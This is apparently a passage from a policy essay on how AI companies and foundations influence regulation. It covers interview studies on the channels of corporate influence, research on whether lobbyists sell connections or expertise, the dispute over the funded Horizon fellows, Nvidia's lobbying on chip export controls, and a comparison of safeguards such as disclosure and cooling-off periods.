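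In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Ezell and colleagues count an outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. The first condition is hard to apply. When they asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals.

Regulatory capture can happen without bribes or lies. Suppose an official needs to know how many ordinary servers a threshold would cover, and only the manufacturers have that information. They answer truthfully but choose the forecast that suits them, and the official has no other source to check it against. This is roughly what happened with the 2002 computer threshold, which was based on an over-optimistic industry forecast.

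Companies can sometimes influence a rule more by helping regulators than by resisting them. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia had wanted no limit, and might have had more say over where the limit was set if it had taken another approach. The equipment makers cooperated up to a point and persuaded many officials that narrow, targeted rules would work. They kept much of their business in China, which one person familiar with the talks thought "may actually have been a mistake".

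Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which ones mattered.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
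| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials see | 9 |
| The prestige of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. The counts reflect what experts found plausible when prompted, not how often each channel of influence changed a rule. The study also covered only corporate influence, so it offers little evidence about foundations.

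A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. The staffer also said that offices with more technical staff are less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. Those offices may hold back because engineers spot unworkable ideas, or because a debate about chip speeds leaves out people who would question whether the chips should be sold at all. Specialists can at least tell officials which parts of a decision are not technical.

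Newer studies look for influence in a wider range of evidence. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched news coverage of large AI events for signs of corporate influence. They identified 27 established patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, and compared the methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles can show that companies use a tactic, but journalists write about conflict more than about routine advice, so the articles cannot show how often it works. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for influence in the assumptions that senators and witnesses shared at six Senate hearings. A comparison of draft and final rules would miss these assumptions, but it is even harder to prove that a company introduced them.

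Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws the more radical conclusion that courts should mostly apply general law on fraud, harm and contracts, because legislators cannot learn enough about fast-moving technology and the best-organised companies will shape any new rules. This is a serious argument about chatbots that defame people, but it is much weaker for export controls, because nobody can sue a foreign army for how it uses a chip.

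### Do lobbyists sell knowledge or connections?

Companies often defend lobbying as a way to inform officials. The economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi tested this in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), using American federal lobbying records. They treated campaign donations as the sign of a connection between a lobbyist and a politician. When politicians moved to committees that covered a different subject, the lobbyists connected to them tended to take up that subject too. If lobbyists sold only knowledge, a health specialist would keep working on health even after a connected politician moved to a defence committee.

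The researchers also found that knowledge mattered, as even politicians of the opposite party listened to one group of specialists. But connections raised lobbyists' pay more consistently than expertise did. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen had similarly found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office, though they presumably knew as much as before.

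Both studies measure what clients pay for, which may differ from what changes a law. They also cover Congress, where members move between subjects more often than a licensing engineer does. Clients may pay for connections partly because they get good information to the right person. Still, an official who hears mainly from well-connected lobbyists mostly gets the information that clients have paid to deliver.

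### The dispute over funded fellows

Foundations can also pay for access. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows whom Horizon had placed in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article said the wider network was pushing policymakers to prioritize preventing AI catastrophe, which could crowd out other concerns and benefit AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023) in Fortune named OpenAI and Anthropic among those companies.

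The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that the licensing system some in the network favoured would entrench a few large companies, according to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile retelling of the Politico report. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on policies in which their funder had a stake.

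Horizon replied that its programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for their views, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

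Both sides could be right. Horizon could affect policy without telling fellows what to advise if people worried about catastrophic risk are more likely to apply. But the critics did not identify any clause a fellow had written or any vote a fellow had changed. The claim of a takeover soon looked exaggerated. In 2024, Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a campaign against strict AI rules led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Representative Ted Lieu, who had earlier called for regulation of advanced models, now said he would need to know the specific threat before legislating.

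In December 2023 Politico reported that Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for other AI staffers in Congress, so Congress would not have had neutral advisers even without Open Philanthropy's money. The chip controls are better evidence of Open Philanthropy's influence than the fellowships, because it provided $55 million to launch CSET in 2019. It could not have known which researchers would enter government two years later, but it had paid for much of their preparation.

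### What happens when officials shut industry out

If an agency refused to meet companies to avoid their influence, Reinsch argues in his CSIS column, its officials would fall behind the technology. They would also lose intelligence about smuggling, because exporters can see who is trying to buy a product illegally and where the buyers are.

Companies can also still lobby the White House when an agency limits their contact with its staff. While BIS was cutting its contacts in 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the company's case on the H20 directly to President Trump. In August the president called the chip "obsolete". Two analysts told The Wire China that this sounded like Nvidia's private talking points. The similar wording may reflect Nvidia's influence, but many people call an old product obsolete. An engineer at BIS could have pointed out that the H20 reads memory faster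 than the H100. Nvidia's position was that commercial chips pose no greater threat than jetliners and pickup trucks, which the government does not control in the same way.

Meetings between engineers on both sides are therefore probably safer than meetings between executives and politicians, provided the officials can check what they hear.

### What each safeguard prevents and costs

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | Cost or weakness |
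|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of funding, jobs and meetings | Officials mistaking an interested adviser for a neutral one | Cheap, but of little use to an official who has nobody else to ask |
| Balanced committee membership | One industry speaking for all experts | Slower agreement, and unpaid seats still favour people whose employers cover the cost |
| Cooling-off periods | Officials pleasing a future employer, or selling access afterwards | Specialists with few other employers may refuse government jobs |
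| Publicly funded expertise | Dependence on company facts | Salaries every year, and knowledge that goes out of date |
| Published reasons for each number | A company's figure becoming law unnoticed | Staff time, and the risk of revealing intelligence |

Disclosure is the easiest place to start, but people still neglect it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent paper on AI policy had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies. The five included a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI firms. Their arguments may have been sound, but a legislator would have wanted to know about those ties. However, most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would restrain industry.

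Cooling-off rules leave a gap for officials who write regulations. American law bars senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year or more. Its permanent ban covers only matters with specific parties, such as a contract or a licence, so it usually doesn't apply to a rule for a whole industry. Former officials can also advise a company without contacting the government themselves. Chhabra later joined Anthropic, which supports strict chip controls and has hired other former White House advisers, as The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reported. A job taken years later is poor evidence of anyone's motives in 2021. A much longer ban would make it harder for the government to hire in a field where nearly everyone with current knowledge has worked for a developer or might want to.

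Government experts do the most to reduce regulators' dependence on companies, and they cost little compared with the value of the trade at stake. Ten engineers paid the top ordinary federal salary of 2025 would cost about $2 million a year before benefits, less than 1 percent of BIS's budget for fiscal 2026. They would still need company data, but they could test a chip themselves or ask a competitor whether a company's forecast was plausible.

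Publishing the reasons for a rule would help outsiders most, because it would make the tests of influence much easier to apply. The agency could publish the one-page case for each number and name whoever proposed it. Where the reasons are secret, officials could give the full file to GAO at once and publish it after five years, when most of the chips in question would be off the market.
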